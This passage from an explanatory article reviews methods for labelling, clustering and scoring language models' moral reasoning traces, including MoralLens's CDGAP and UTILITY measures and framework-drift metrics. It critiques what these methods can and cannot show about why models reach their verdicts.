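Each chunk starts as its own cluster. The program scores every pair of clusters by the similarity of their two least similar chunks, one from each cluster, and merges the pair with the highest score. It repeats this until any further merger would put two chunks with a similarity below 0.75 in the same cluster.

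This strict rule leaves some clusters separate even though they express the same idea in different words. So in a second stage, the program takes each pair of clusters with an average similarity above 0.75, shows GPT-4o-mini a few sentences from each, and asks whether the two belong together. It combines a group of clusters only if GPT-4o-mini approves at least half of the possible pairs in the group.

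The researchers made both stages strict because an earlier version had merged too much. It joined any two chunks that were similar enough, so a chain of similarities could bring unrelated chunks into one cluster. In the school-bus case, the chain might run from "she could crash the bus" to "she could be hurt in a crash", then to "reporting her could hurt her", then to "it could hurt her trust in doctors". A cluster with all four would mix Danger with Secrecy.

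Negation can also cause errors in clustering moral traces. An embedding model may give similar vectors to "The doctor should report her" and "The doctor should not report her" because they share almost all their words. Researchers should check for such pairs before treating a cluster as one idea.

Clustering can find a consideration that nobody expected. If several traces mention that the driver would lose her income, a clustering program could group those sentences, but none of the labels Secrecy, Danger and Alternative would cover them. A fixed taxonomy is better for comparing questions or models because its labels stay the same. Clusters from the school-bus case would be about seizures and buses, and most would be useless for a case about euthanasia.

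Clustering also involves human choices, because someone has to set the similarity threshold that determines which sentences count as the same pattern. With a threshold above 0.75, sentences about danger to the children and sentences about danger to other drivers might form separate clusters. With one below 0.75, both might merge with sentences about danger to the patient.

### From labels to counts and graphs

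Once the steps have labels, a researcher can count how often each label occurs, where in the trace it occurs, or which label follows it. Merging neighbouring steps with the same label in the ten school-bus traces gives these counts:

| | Next: Secrecy | Next: Danger | Next: Alternative | Next: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of trace | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Secrecy | – | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Danger | 1 | – | 5 | 3 |
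| Alternative | 0 | 0 | – | 6 |

Danger follows Secrecy in seven of nine cases, or 78%. That figure depends on merging the sentences of each passage into one step. If every passage about secrecy had two sentences and the researcher counted each sentence separately, there would be 18 Secrecy steps, and Danger would follow only seven of them, or 39%.

The table also loses some of the order. It shows that Danger can follow Secrecy and that Secrecy can follow Danger, so a reader could infer the sequence Secrecy → Danger → Secrecy, which none of the ten traces contains. Studying longer sequences requires keeping the original sequences.

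A graph can show the same information, with a node for each label and an arrow for each transition. Each trace follows the arrows from the start to a verdict. The global chain-of-thought researchers built graphs like this from their clusters. Their traces averaged 316 tokens but only 33 nodes, and the graphs took up about 1/35 as much storage as the text. When plotted, the graphs were still dense and tangled, with no obvious structure.

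#### Testing a graph by prediction

To test whether the graphs had kept useful information, the researchers tried to use them to predict how often the model would answer correctly. For each puzzle, they took about 100 unfinished traces, had the model continue each one 150 times, and measured the proportion of correct answers. Their program then estimated that proportion by averaging the outcomes of the 20 complete traces whose walks best matched the unfinished one, giving better matches more weight.

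Some nodes are more informative than others, so each matching node $v$ had a weight of $1-H(v)$. Here $H(v)$ is the entropy of the answers reached by traces that pass through the node, a measure of how mixed those answers are:

$$H(v)=-\sum_a p_a(v)\log_2 p_a(v)$$

In this formula, $p_a(v)$ is the share of those traces that end in answer $a$. With two possible answers, the entropy is 0 if all the traces end in the same answer and 1 if they split evenly between the two.

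In the school-bus sample, eight of the nine traces that mention Danger end in "Report", which gives Danger a weight of about 0.50. Only four of the six traces that mention Alternative end in "Report", which gives Alternative a weight of 0.08. A node shared by all ten traces would have a weight of 0.28, because eight of the ten end in "Report". In this small invented sample, mentioning danger therefore predicts the verdict better than mentioning an alternative.

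Across six test puzzles, the graphs had the lowest average error of the methods tried, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro given 20 example traces. Matching the text directly, without clusters, gave larger errors than guessing 50% every time. But none of the methods predicted very well, and when the outcome was close to 50/50, the graphs did worse than the versions without clusters. The clusters preserved some real regularities, but a node can predict an answer without helping to produce it.

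#### Graphs of strategies

The researchers also built simpler graphs, with one node per strategy. A strong language model read about 100 of the 1,000 traces and listed the strategies and words typical of each. A program then searched all the traces for those words. This worked better than asking a language model to label the traces directly, which was unreliable.

On a problem about how many binary digits a number has, the traces used only two main strategies, but many switched back and forth between them, often to re-check the result. Counting how many traces used each strategy would have hidden this switching. A researcher could similarly summarise a moral trace that keeps returning to the same two considerations.

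Researchers can also compare counts before and after a particular moment in the trace. Belkhiter and colleagues had models give an answer after every step and found the first step at which the answer was correct, which on average came within the first third of the trace. Models commonly restated the problem and recalled definitions before that step, and commonly verified their work and stated final conclusions after it. On a moral question, a researcher could instead look for the first step at which the model gives the verdict it ends with.

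### Checking labels against human readers

The argument that a pattern can explain a verdict starts from the premise that the labels accurately describe the text. Their accuracy depends heavily on what the annotators have to decide.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two researchers and an LLM judge classified 100 mathematical traces by whether the model was mainly trying to solve the problem or concluding that it was unsolvable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared human and machine labels on 99 traces about everyday moral conflicts. Their annotators saw only the first third of the analysis when deciding whether the model had committed early to a verdict, so the ending couldn't influence them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three small language models gave every sentence exactly one label without being shown which model had written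 it or whether that model's answer was correct.

| Study | What the annotators decided | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Solving the problem or calling it unsolvable | Judge and each human | 0.94 |
| *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* | Type of each sentence | Three LLM judges | 0.72 |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Early commitment | Judge and humans | 0.71 |
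| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Whether verification occurs | Judge and humans | 0.65 |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Quality of the verification | Judge and humans | 0.58 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | Type of each step | GPT-4o-mini and three other models | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Ozeki and colleagues | Type of reasoning in the whole trace | Two humans | 0.29 and 0.15 |

Kappa depends partly on how common each label is, so small differences between studies mean little. Still, annotators agreed well on what a trace was trying to do and poorly on what kind of reasoning it contained. Several of these comparisons also involve only language models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with itself quite well when it labelled the same steps five times (0.78 on a version of kappa for several annotators), but a judge can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always applies the Danger label to the patient's own risk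 of injury.

A single agreement figure can hide weak spots. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, the judge's kappa against the experts was 0.811 over all decisions together, but 0.594 when averaged equally across categories. Agreement was worst for some rare categories, including identifying the cause of an error and imagining how things might have gone otherwise. The researchers conclude that this deeper kind of reflection is rare in models' traces, but it would look rarer than it is if their judge tends to miss it.

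They also checked whether their four main differences between correct and incorrect traces also appeared in the expert labels. Each estimate from the judge's labels fell within the interval estimated from the experts' labels. However, the experts labelled only 30 traces, and all four intervals include zero, so their labels are compatible with the findings but don't confirm them.

Labelling mistakes matter less when counting behaviours than when identifying sequences of them. The three judges in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* often disagreed on whether a sentence corrected an error or changed strategy, yet their estimates of how often each behaviour occurred per problem were strongly correlated (0.85). In a sequence of three labels, a judge that gets each label right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all three right only 73% of the time.

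#### When two people disagree about the reasoning

The low figures from Ozeki and colleagues come from a study of inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgment can differ. One example is the inference from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home." This is valid in standard logics of obligation, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Most people reject it, because it sounds like permission to burn the bottle.

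Two annotators read 34 traces from each of two related Qwen3 models, one a reasoning model and the other an ordinary model told to reason step by step. They labelled each trace as Formal, Everyday, Mixed or Undetermined. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the ordinary one, and most of the disagreement was between Formal and Mixed.

The ordinary model's trace about the bottle, for instance, contains both the point that burning plastic is harmful and a mention of the logical rule for "or". One annotator labeled it Everyday and the other labeled it Mixed. Either label is defensible, because the instructions didn't specify how much logic makes a trace Mixed.

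The annotators had also answered simpler questions about each trace, such as whether it contained explicit logical expressions or appeals to ordinary understanding. Ozeki and colleagues derived new labels from these answers by a fixed rule. A trace with only logical cues became Formal, one with only everyday cues became Everyday, and one with both became Conflict. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the ordinary one.

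Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the reasoning model's traces contain clear signals that the annotators had combined in different ways, while the ordinary model's traces are themselves more ambiguous. This is plausible, but the sample is small, at 34 traces per model, the two models had received different instructions, and even a score of 0.48 reflects a lot of disagreement.

The same difficulty arises with ethical frameworks, which Huang and colleagues used an LLM judge to assign to 14,384 reasoning steps. The sentence "A doctor has a duty to prevent deaths" mentions both a duty and an outcome, so an annotator choosing between deontology and utilitarianism must decide which matters more. It would be more reliable to ask separately whether the sentence mentions a duty and whether it mentions an outcome, and to publish the rule for choosing a framework from the answers.

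### Why agreement does not reveal causes

Two models could write exactly the same trace about the school bus, even if the sentence about the children changes the verdict in one model and the other had already fixed its verdict when it finished reading the question. Human annotators and LLM judges see the same words, so they give the same labels, with the same kappa. High agreement is evidence that the labels fit the text, but it can't distinguish between these two models. Kasat and colleagues raise the same concern about sorting moral justifications into stages.

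*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares labels from LLM judges with labels based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Any two of the three judges agreed on 77% to 82% of labels, but the judges differed systematically from the activation-based labels. The paper attributes this to steps that look like real deliberation but aren't. But the activation-based labels could also be wrong, and the categories overlap, since 68.4% of the steps classed as unfaithful met several criteria. The judges' agreement with one another can't show which explanation is right.

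Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested LLM readers on questions with more objective answers. They created nine trace-reading tasks, several of which involve predicting what a model will do next. They usually found the correct answer by running the model many times from the same point. They compared GPT-5.2, which read the traces, with simpler methods trained on labelled examples. These included probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations, and TF-IDF, which uses only the words in the trace and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

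The simpler methods beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. The gap was especially large in predicting whether the model Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of "yes" cases it got right by the share of "no" cases it got right. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores 0. On problems unlike those used for training or examples, GPT-5.2 scored below chance because it predicted that the reasoning would end soon in at least 93% of the traces, when the true figure was 50%.

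LLM judges may still be good at labelling. Recognising a sentence about danger is much easier than predicting when a model will stop, and the simpler methods had the advantage of being trained on each task. Ivanova and colleagues also tried only one reader model and say that better prompts might exist. But the results show that a capable reader can miss information about a model's behaviour. Some of that information was in the text, since TF-IDF also beat GPT-5.2 at predicting when the reasoning would stop.

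Another of the nine tasks, closer to the school-bus case, is to determine whether a trace leads to the model's usual answer or to a less common one, like the two traces out of ten that ended in "Do not report". Most methods, including the probes, scored between 0.25 and 0.41. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the signal may be too subtle for current methods, or that the model's internal state may not differ between the two kinds of trace in a way a classifier could learn.

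## Which moral considerations the traces cite

Samway and colleagues used a labelling framework they call MoralLens to count the rationales that models cite in dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The dilemmas are based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made more than 40 million choices about whom such a car should save.

In each of the 640 dilemmas, the car will kill one of two groups, each with one to five people. The people differ in age, gender, fitness or social status (doctor, executive, criminal or homeless person). Some dilemmas pair groups of equal size, such as a boy and an elderly man, while others pair one person with several.

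The researchers sorted their 16 rationales under two ethical theories:

| Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the greater number of lives | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save whoever would live longer | Choose at random |
| Save whoever could contribute more to society | Save the more vulnerable |
| Save whoever has contributed more in the past | Save the disadvantaged |
| Save whoever has more dependents | Follow the law |
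| Save whoever would inspire others most | Save the innocent before wrongdoers |
| Save the stronger, who is more likely to survive | Give weight to the well-being of animals |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone has a better chance of surviving | Favour humans over animals |

The LLM judge found an average of 1.72 rationales per response. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.820 against labels from two graduate students in machine learning.

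### CDGAP and UTILITY

CDGAP measures which theory a model's reasons belong to. It is the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones:

$$\text{CDGAP}=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$C$ and $D$ are the total weights of the consequentialist and deontological rationales, respectively. The judge lists the most relevant rationale first, so the first has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. A CDGAP of +1 means all the rationales are consequentialist, and −1 means all are deontological.

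UTILITY measures what the model chooses when the groups differ in size:

$$\text{UTILITY}=\frac{\text{extra people the model saved}}{\text{extra people it could have saved}}$$

In a choice between one person and five, the model can save four extra people. It scores 0 if it always saves the smaller group and 1 if it always saves the larger.

Here are four invented responses:

| Dilemma | Choice | Rationales, most relevant first | $C$ | $D$ |
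|---|---|---|---|---|
| One girl or five elderly women | The women | Number of lives; vulnerability | 1 | 0.5 |
| One doctor or two homeless people | The doctor | Future contribution | 1 | 0 |
| One man or one woman | The man | Equality; random choice | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two boys or two elderly men | The boys | Equality; length of life | 0.5 | 1 |

In total, $C$ is 2.5 and $D$ is 3, so CDGAP is −0.5 / 5.5, or about −0.09. But CDGAP is +0.60 for the two dilemmas with unequal groups and −0.67 for the two with equal groups.

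Only the first two dilemmas count towards UTILITY. The model saved four of a possible five extra people, which gives 0.8, but it chose the larger group in only one of the two dilemmas, a rate of 0.5. Samway and colleagues describe UTILITY both as a ratio of people and as how often a model picks the larger group, and this example shows that the two can differ.

### Reasoning before and after the decision

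The averages across models were as follows:

| Dilemmas | CDGAP, reasoning first | CDGAP, decision first | UTILITY, reasoning first | UTILITY, decision first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.052 | 0.230 | 0.792 | 0.641 |
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 | 0.783 | 0.610 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 | 0.769 | 0.632 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 | 0.795 | 0.648 |

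In Samway and colleagues' data, reasoning before the decision is more deontological than explanations after it in all four kinds of dilemma. But their average doesn't support the abstract's claim that chains of thought "tend to favor deontological principles". A CDGAP of 0.052 means that about 53% of the weighted rationales were consequentialist and 47% deontological.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of dilemmas. Reasoning before the decision was clearly consequentialist when the people differed in age and somewhat deontological when they differed in gender. A study with more dilemmas about gender could have reported a negative average for the same models.

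Even the relative shift has more than one possible cause. The decision-first prompt changed the order and also asked for "Reasoning" instead of a "Scratchpad", and the study did not test either change alone.

Models that decided first also saved the larger group less often, so their explanations had to defend different choices. If a model saves one doctor instead of five criminals, the obvious justification is the doctor's future contribution, which counts as consequentialist. Samway and colleagues similarly suggest that models deciding first rely on associations learned in training and then construct a consequentialist justification. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice under both prompts would show how much of the shift in justifications comes from the different choices.

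### Equal and unequal groups

Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist reasons when they were unequal. This difference was larger in models with higher scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but MMLU scores did not correlate significantly with CDGAP across all dilemmas.

Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, but a model could produce the same split by following one fixed rule, "save more lives, and if the numbers are equal, treat everyone equally". The dilemmas partly create the difference, since nobody can argue for saving the greater number when the numbers are equal.

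### Reasoning models and preference training

The researchers compared six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models. CDGAP was between 0.03 and 0.34 higher in five of the reasoning models, but 0.05 lower in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3. UTILITY was higher in all six reasoning models. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.041 and p = 0.043).

Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make models better at weighing numbers. But the paired models also differ in other ways. Only the ordinary models had a prompt asking for reasoning, and the reasoning models mostly ran at a lower temperature. Two of the pairs each compare one Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. CDGAP rose by 0.17 and 0.22 in these pairs, so at least some of the shift can occur without changing the model.

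They also studied preference training in four models whose developers had published versions from before and after it. The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable and the other less probable. CDGAP fell by 0.05 to 0.15 in the three larger models and rose by 0.07 in the smallest, Instella 3B.

| Change | Effect on CDGAP | Effect on UTILITY |
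|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the decision, not after | −0.178 | +0.151 |
| Reasoning model, not ordinary model (average of six pairs) | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Preference training | Lower in three models, higher in one | Higher in all four |

UTILITY rose in all three comparisons, but CDGAP moved in both directions. The researchers also found no strong correlation between the two measures across models. Mostly deontological reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will save the larger group.

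### Citing a reason and acting on it

Individual rationales were more closely related to choices than CDGAP was. For each rationale, Samway and colleagues correlated how often models cited it with their UTILITY. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasoning before the decision than for explanations after it. The researchers suggest that chains of thought therefore give "more faithful insights" into how models decide, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

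This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the correlations are weak evidence for it because each data point is a whole model. Suppose one model mentions the number of lives in 80% of its traces and saves the larger group 90% of the time, while a second mentions it in 40% of its traces and saves the larger group 60% of the time. Pairs like this produce a positive correlation even if the second model saves the larger group equally often whether or not a trace mentions the number. In that case, the mention would make no difference to the second model's verdicts.

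More capable models had higher UTILITY, and they gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups were unequal. Capability could therefore affect both the reasons and the choices without either affecting the other.

Comparing individual traces from the same model would be more informative. But a trace that gives reasons for saving five people will usually end with the choice to save them, whether or not those reasons produced the choice. Finding out whether they did requires altering the trace and checking whether the choice changes.

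The reasons a model gives don't always support its choice. In one published response, the model has to choose between saving five men and five homeless people. It first recommends a random choice, then leans towards whichever group people might see as having higher social standing, and then saves the homeless people. The response is labelled "Pick Randomly" and "Save the Underprivileged", although it gives no argument for favouring the underprivileged.

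Blandfort and colleagues used labels that address part of this problem. Their judge marks each rationale as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on. In another MoralLens example, a model choosing between saving two homeless people and two executives writes that a coin flip would be morally preferable but that it can't flip a coin. It then saves the homeless people, reasoning that they may lack the resources to recover from an injury. MoralLens counts random choice among its reasons. Under the three-status scheme, a judge would probably mark random choice as mentioned but not acted on, and vulnerability as acted on. The judge still infers "acted on" from the text, however, and could be wrong about what determined the model's choice.

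### Profiles with eleven dimensions

Other researchers have described models using more than two theories. In *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, Mahajan (2025) gave three models three dilemmas in which safety principles conflict, such as whether to reveal that someone has a contagious disease. Each model answered each dilemma ten times, for a total of 90 responses.

Mahajan's program scored every response on eleven ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and care ethics. It compared each sentence with three to five model sentences for each framework, using the angle between their vectors, and it counted words from a list for each framework. It then combined the two scores:

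$$v_i=s_i+0.4\,d_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity score for framework $i$ and $d_i$ is its word-list score. The program divided the eleven results by their sum so that they added up to 1.

A clustering program sorted the profiles into three groups, using one additional feature, the share of safety language that concerned risks to whole systems. Mahajan named the groups rule-based conservatism, contextual pragmatism and balanced integration. To check whether the groups depended on the hand-made word lists, he ran the clustering again without them. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.475, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

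Mahajan considers this support for the clusters, but many responses were grouped differently once the word lists were removed. The models also drew on a similar range of frameworks. Their average entropy was between 2.80 and 2.83 bits, equivalent to drawing equally on about seven frameworks, and the differences between models were not significant. The models differed most clearly in form. QwQ, one of the two reasoning models, averaged 18 reasoning steps per response, while Gemma 3 averaged six.

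This method can also confuse endorsement with rejection. The sentence "It would be wrong to sacrifice one patient for the greater good" rejects the utilitarian view, but it would probably resemble a utilitarian model sentence because it contains utilitarian vocabulary. An LLM judge that reads the whole argument is less likely to make this mistake.

### Models' explanations of their own ethics

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models how they make moral decisions, then gave them well-known dilemmas and asked them to explain their choices. They report a "rationalist, consequentialist emphasis" in all six.

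Part of the evidence comes from the models' rankings of five moral foundations from the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Four models ranked care first and fairness second, and the other two reversed that order. Neuman and colleagues treat care and fairness as consequentialist and the other three foundations as deontological, so these rankings count as a consequentialist result.

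The models' answers to the dilemmas were more mixed. Five of the six would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, only Gemini would do it. Mistral declined to choose in both cases. GPT-4o's reason for refusing to push the man was that it is "morally wrong to intentionally take an innocent person's life", a standard deontological argument.

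All six models also answered that a man named Heinz was right to steal a drug to save his dying wife. Neuman and colleagues interpret this as consequentialist too. But Claude 3.5 gave the reason that the right to life takes precedence over property rights, which a deontologist could also argue.

*Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with seven models and newly written dilemmas, again found that every model emphasised care and fairness most. GPT-4o did the scoring, even though it was one of the seven. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models rely heavily on outcome-oriented frameworks in English and several other languages.

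### Why the studies disagree

*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral choices, reports almost the opposite result, a nearly universal "deontological default". Much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

| Study | Material | What counts as deontological | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | Reasoning before and after a choice | Equality, vulnerability, random choice, law and similar reasons | Nearly even before the choice, more consequentialist after it |
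| Neuman and colleagues | Self-descriptions, choices and explanations | Following rules; loyalty, authority and purity | Mostly consequentialist |
| *CORDA* | Choices between actions | Avoiding direct harm even if total harm is greater | Mostly deontological |

The most important difference is how harm is treated. Neuman and colleagues classify preventing harm as consequentialist, while *CORDA* classifies avoiding causing direct harm as deontological. *CORDA*'s approach is close to a definition from moral psychology, also used in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which a deontological inclination means treating harmful acts as unacceptable in themselves. A trace containing only "we must not harm the patient" could be classified as either consequentialist or deontological.

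*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral reasons given by people and models. It reports that the prohibition of injury and harm was the most frequent principle in everyday cases, making up 41.3% of the principles cited by people, 34.7% of those cited by frontier models and 37.7% of those cited by open models. Counting a category this large under one moral theory instead of another could reverse a study's conclusion.

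The dilemmas also matter. In MoralLens, the car kills someone whichever option the model picks, so a model cannot refuse to cause harm. In the footbridge case it can, and most models that answered that case did refuse.

Whether the text came before or after the decision may explain another part of the disagreement. Neuman and colleagues asked for explanations after the models had chosen, and Samway and colleagues also found more consequentialist reasons in explanations given after a decision.

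Finally, the considerations models cite depend on the task. Zhu and Lazar (2026) used dilemmas from *MoReBench*, the benchmark with expert-written criteria, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. Three frontier models scored between 68.2% and 71.9% against the experts' criteria when they answered the dilemmas freely. When the same models wrote their own lists of criteria, the lists contained 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points. The difference was larger for small models, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 53.5% to 86.2%.

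The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a free answer had to fulfil a criterion, whereas a list only had to express the same moral point, which is easier. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a consideration it omits. If a model never mentions the driver's income in the school-bus case, it may have judged the point too minor to include, or the prompt may not have called for a complete list.

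### What a single theory label loses

MoralLens classifies "Egalitarianism", its label for treating everyone as morally equal, as deontological. But "every life has equal value" can support different conclusions. One person might infer that the car should choose at random, so that everyone has an equal chance. A utilitarian might infer that it should save five people instead of one, because five lives of equal value count for more than one.

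The results fit the second use at least as well as the first. Across models, citing egalitarianism more often in reasoning before the decision correlated strongly with higher UTILITY. Samway and colleagues take this to mean that models which save more people also consider the value of every human life. That is plausible, but it would mean that egalitarianism, which CDGAP counts against consequentialism, may often be part of a consequentialist argument.

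In the four invented responses above, CDGAP was −0.09 with equality under deontology. For the same responses, CDGAP is +0.64 if equality counts as consequentialist and +0.43 if the researcher leaves it out of both theories. The real average is only 0.052, so moving about 3% of the total weight from consequentialism to deontology would make it negative.

Appeals to vulnerability are also hard to classify. Saving the weaker person counts as consequentialist if the aim is to improve everyone's chance of surviving, and as deontological if the aim is to protect the vulnerable. Many traces mention weakness without specifying the aim. "Follow the law" is ambiguous too, because rule utilitarians also obey rules, on the grounds that general obedience has the best results.

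Broad labels can also hide differences between reasons of the same kind. In cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports that people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), meaning the excuse has no bearing on the duty. Models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for frontier models, 55.8% for open ones), a judgment of the situation that doesn't address the excuse. If a researcher counted both answers as deontological, people and models would appear to reason alike.

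## How reasoning moves from step to step

CDGAP gives one score to a whole trace, so a trace that weighs duty against outcomes in every sentence can get the same score as one that discusses duty first and outcomes later. Telling them apart requires scoring each step separately, which Huang and colleagues did for 3,596 traces from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Each model answered the same 1,200 questions, 400 each from Moral Stories, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, which asks for yes-or-no judgments on everyday cases, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. The prompt fixed the four steps of every trace. At each step, the LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among the five ethical frameworks. The framework with the most points is that step's dominant framework.

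### Three measures of switching

Here are invented scores for two traces about the doctor and the school-bus driver. Trace A relies mainly on the doctor's duties throughout. Trace B starts with the duty of confidentiality, moves to what a conscientious doctor would do, then to a comparison of the possible harms, and ends with the duty to protect the children.

| Trace and step | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Contractualism | Contractarianism |
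|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **60** | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A2 | **50** | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| A3 | **40** | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| A4 | **50** | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B1 | **75** | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B2 | 30 | 10 | **40** | 20 | 0 |
| B3 | 20 | **50** | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B4 | **75** | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The Framework Drift Rate (FDR) is the share of transitions between steps at which the dominant framework changes:

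$$\text{FDR}=\frac{\text{number of switches}}{n-1}$$

A trace with $n=4$ steps has three transitions. Trace A never switches, so its FDR is 0, while Trace B switches at all three transitions, so its FDR is 1.

Framework entropy measures how evenly a trace spreads its points over the frameworks:

$$H=-\sum_f p_f\ln p_f$$

Here $p_f$ is framework $f$'s share of all the points in the trace. In both traces, deontology has 50% of the points, utilitarianism has 25%, and virtue ethics and contractualism have 12.5% each, so both have an entropy of 1.21. The maximum, for an even five-way split, is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. Dividing by the maximum gives a normalised entropy of 0.75 for both. The two traces have the same entropy because entropy doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

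Moral Representation Consistency (MRC) combines these measures with a third, stability, which is the share of steps that have the trace's most common dominant framework:

$$\text{MRC}=\frac{\text{Stability}+(1-\text{FDR})+(1-H_{\text{norm}})}{3}$$

Trace A has a stability of 1 and an MRC of (1 + 1 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.75. Deontology dominates two of the four steps in Trace B, so that trace has a stability of 0.5 and an MRC of (0.5 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.25.

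Small changes in the scores can change these measures a lot. If the judge moved six points from virtue ethics to deontology in step B2, deontology would lead that step by 36 to 34. Trace B's FDR would fall to 0.67 and its MRC would rise to 0.45.

Narrow leads like this are common in the real data. The dominant framework's median score was 35 points, and it received more than half the points in only 8.1% of steps. In one published GPT-5 trace that counts as deontological throughout, deontology and utilitarianism tie at three of the four steps. In one step of a published Qwen2.5 trace, every framework received 20 points, so whether the step counts as a switch depends on how the program breaks ties.

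### How often the models switched

On average, the dominant framework changed at 55.4% of transitions between steps for Qwen2.5, 56.7% for Llama and 57.7% for GPT-5. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of traces kept one framework for all four steps.

The models switch frameworks often, but less than they would if the labels were random. If each step's dominant framework were drawn at random from all five, it would change at 80% of transitions, and fewer than 1% of traces would keep the same one throughout. With only three frameworks, the figures would be 67% and 11%. Some of this continuity may come from the questions, since in all three models, traces on the deontology and virtue questions in ETHICS most often ended in deontology and virtue ethics, respectively.

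Average entropy was 93% to 94% of the maximum, which Huang and colleagues interpret as genuine engagement with several frameworks. But high entropy can also reflect the judge's uncertainty, because a judge will spread its points widely when it is unclear which framework a step belongs to.

The judge also rated whether each switch was logically justified. Huang and colleagues call this score "framework faithfulness", although it doesn't measure whether the trace reflects what produced the verdict. The score averaged 0.185 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 17% of traces had no switch and automatically received a 1, so the traces that did switch must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03. But three human annotators called switches justified in 94.4% of their 90 judgments. Such a large disagreement makes the low scores poor evidence that the switches are arbitrary.

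### The turn to utilitarianism at step three

This table shows the framework with the highest average score at each step. An even split would give each framework 20 points.

| Step | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the issue | Deontology (27.3) | Virtue ethics (24.5) | Deontology (23.9) |
| 2. Intentions and context | Deontology (23.5) | Virtue ethics (27.4) | Virtue ethics (26.4) |
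| 3. Multiple perspectives | Utilitarianism (28.2) | Utilitarianism (28.4) | Utilitarianism (28.7) |
| 4. Form a judgment | Deontology (28.2) | Virtue ethics (25.1) | Utilitarianism (24.6) |

Utilitarianism leads at the third step in every model, though the models differ at the other steps. The wording of the third step may have encouraged this, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that goes through "multiple perspectives" will naturally mention what each person could gain or lose.

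The prompt's history is another reason for caution. In an earlier trial, the prompt included an example whose third step was "Evaluate consequences and harms", and the models often copied the example's step labels. Of GPT-4o's 280 four-step responses, 261 reused the first three labels. The researchers then grouped the models' step descriptions, found that the third was usually about consequences, and reworded that step as "multiple perspectives". The final prompt no longer mentions consequences, but its third step is based on one about them.

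Huang and colleagues report the rise on all three benchmarks, and also when the judge uses a different set of five frameworks. The rise is therefore less likely to come from one set of questions or labels, but it could still be an effect of the prompt, which was the same each time.

In the second set of labels, the judge scored each framework separately from 0 to 100 instead of dividing 100 points among them. GPT-5's third step scored 76.2 for consequentialism and 68.1 for deontology, which was almost as high as deontology's 68.7 at the first step. These separate scores suggest that GPT-5 kept discussing duty and added outcomes, whereas dividing 100 points made it look as if GPT-5 had turned from duty to outcomes.

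### Recurring sequences

A transition matrix gives the probability of each framework at one step, given the dominant framework at the previous step. Deontology and utilitarianism were the most persistent frameworks in all three models, and contractarianism was the least. The probability of utilitarianism at step three ranged from 32.5% to 69.7%, depending on the model and the dominant framework at step two.

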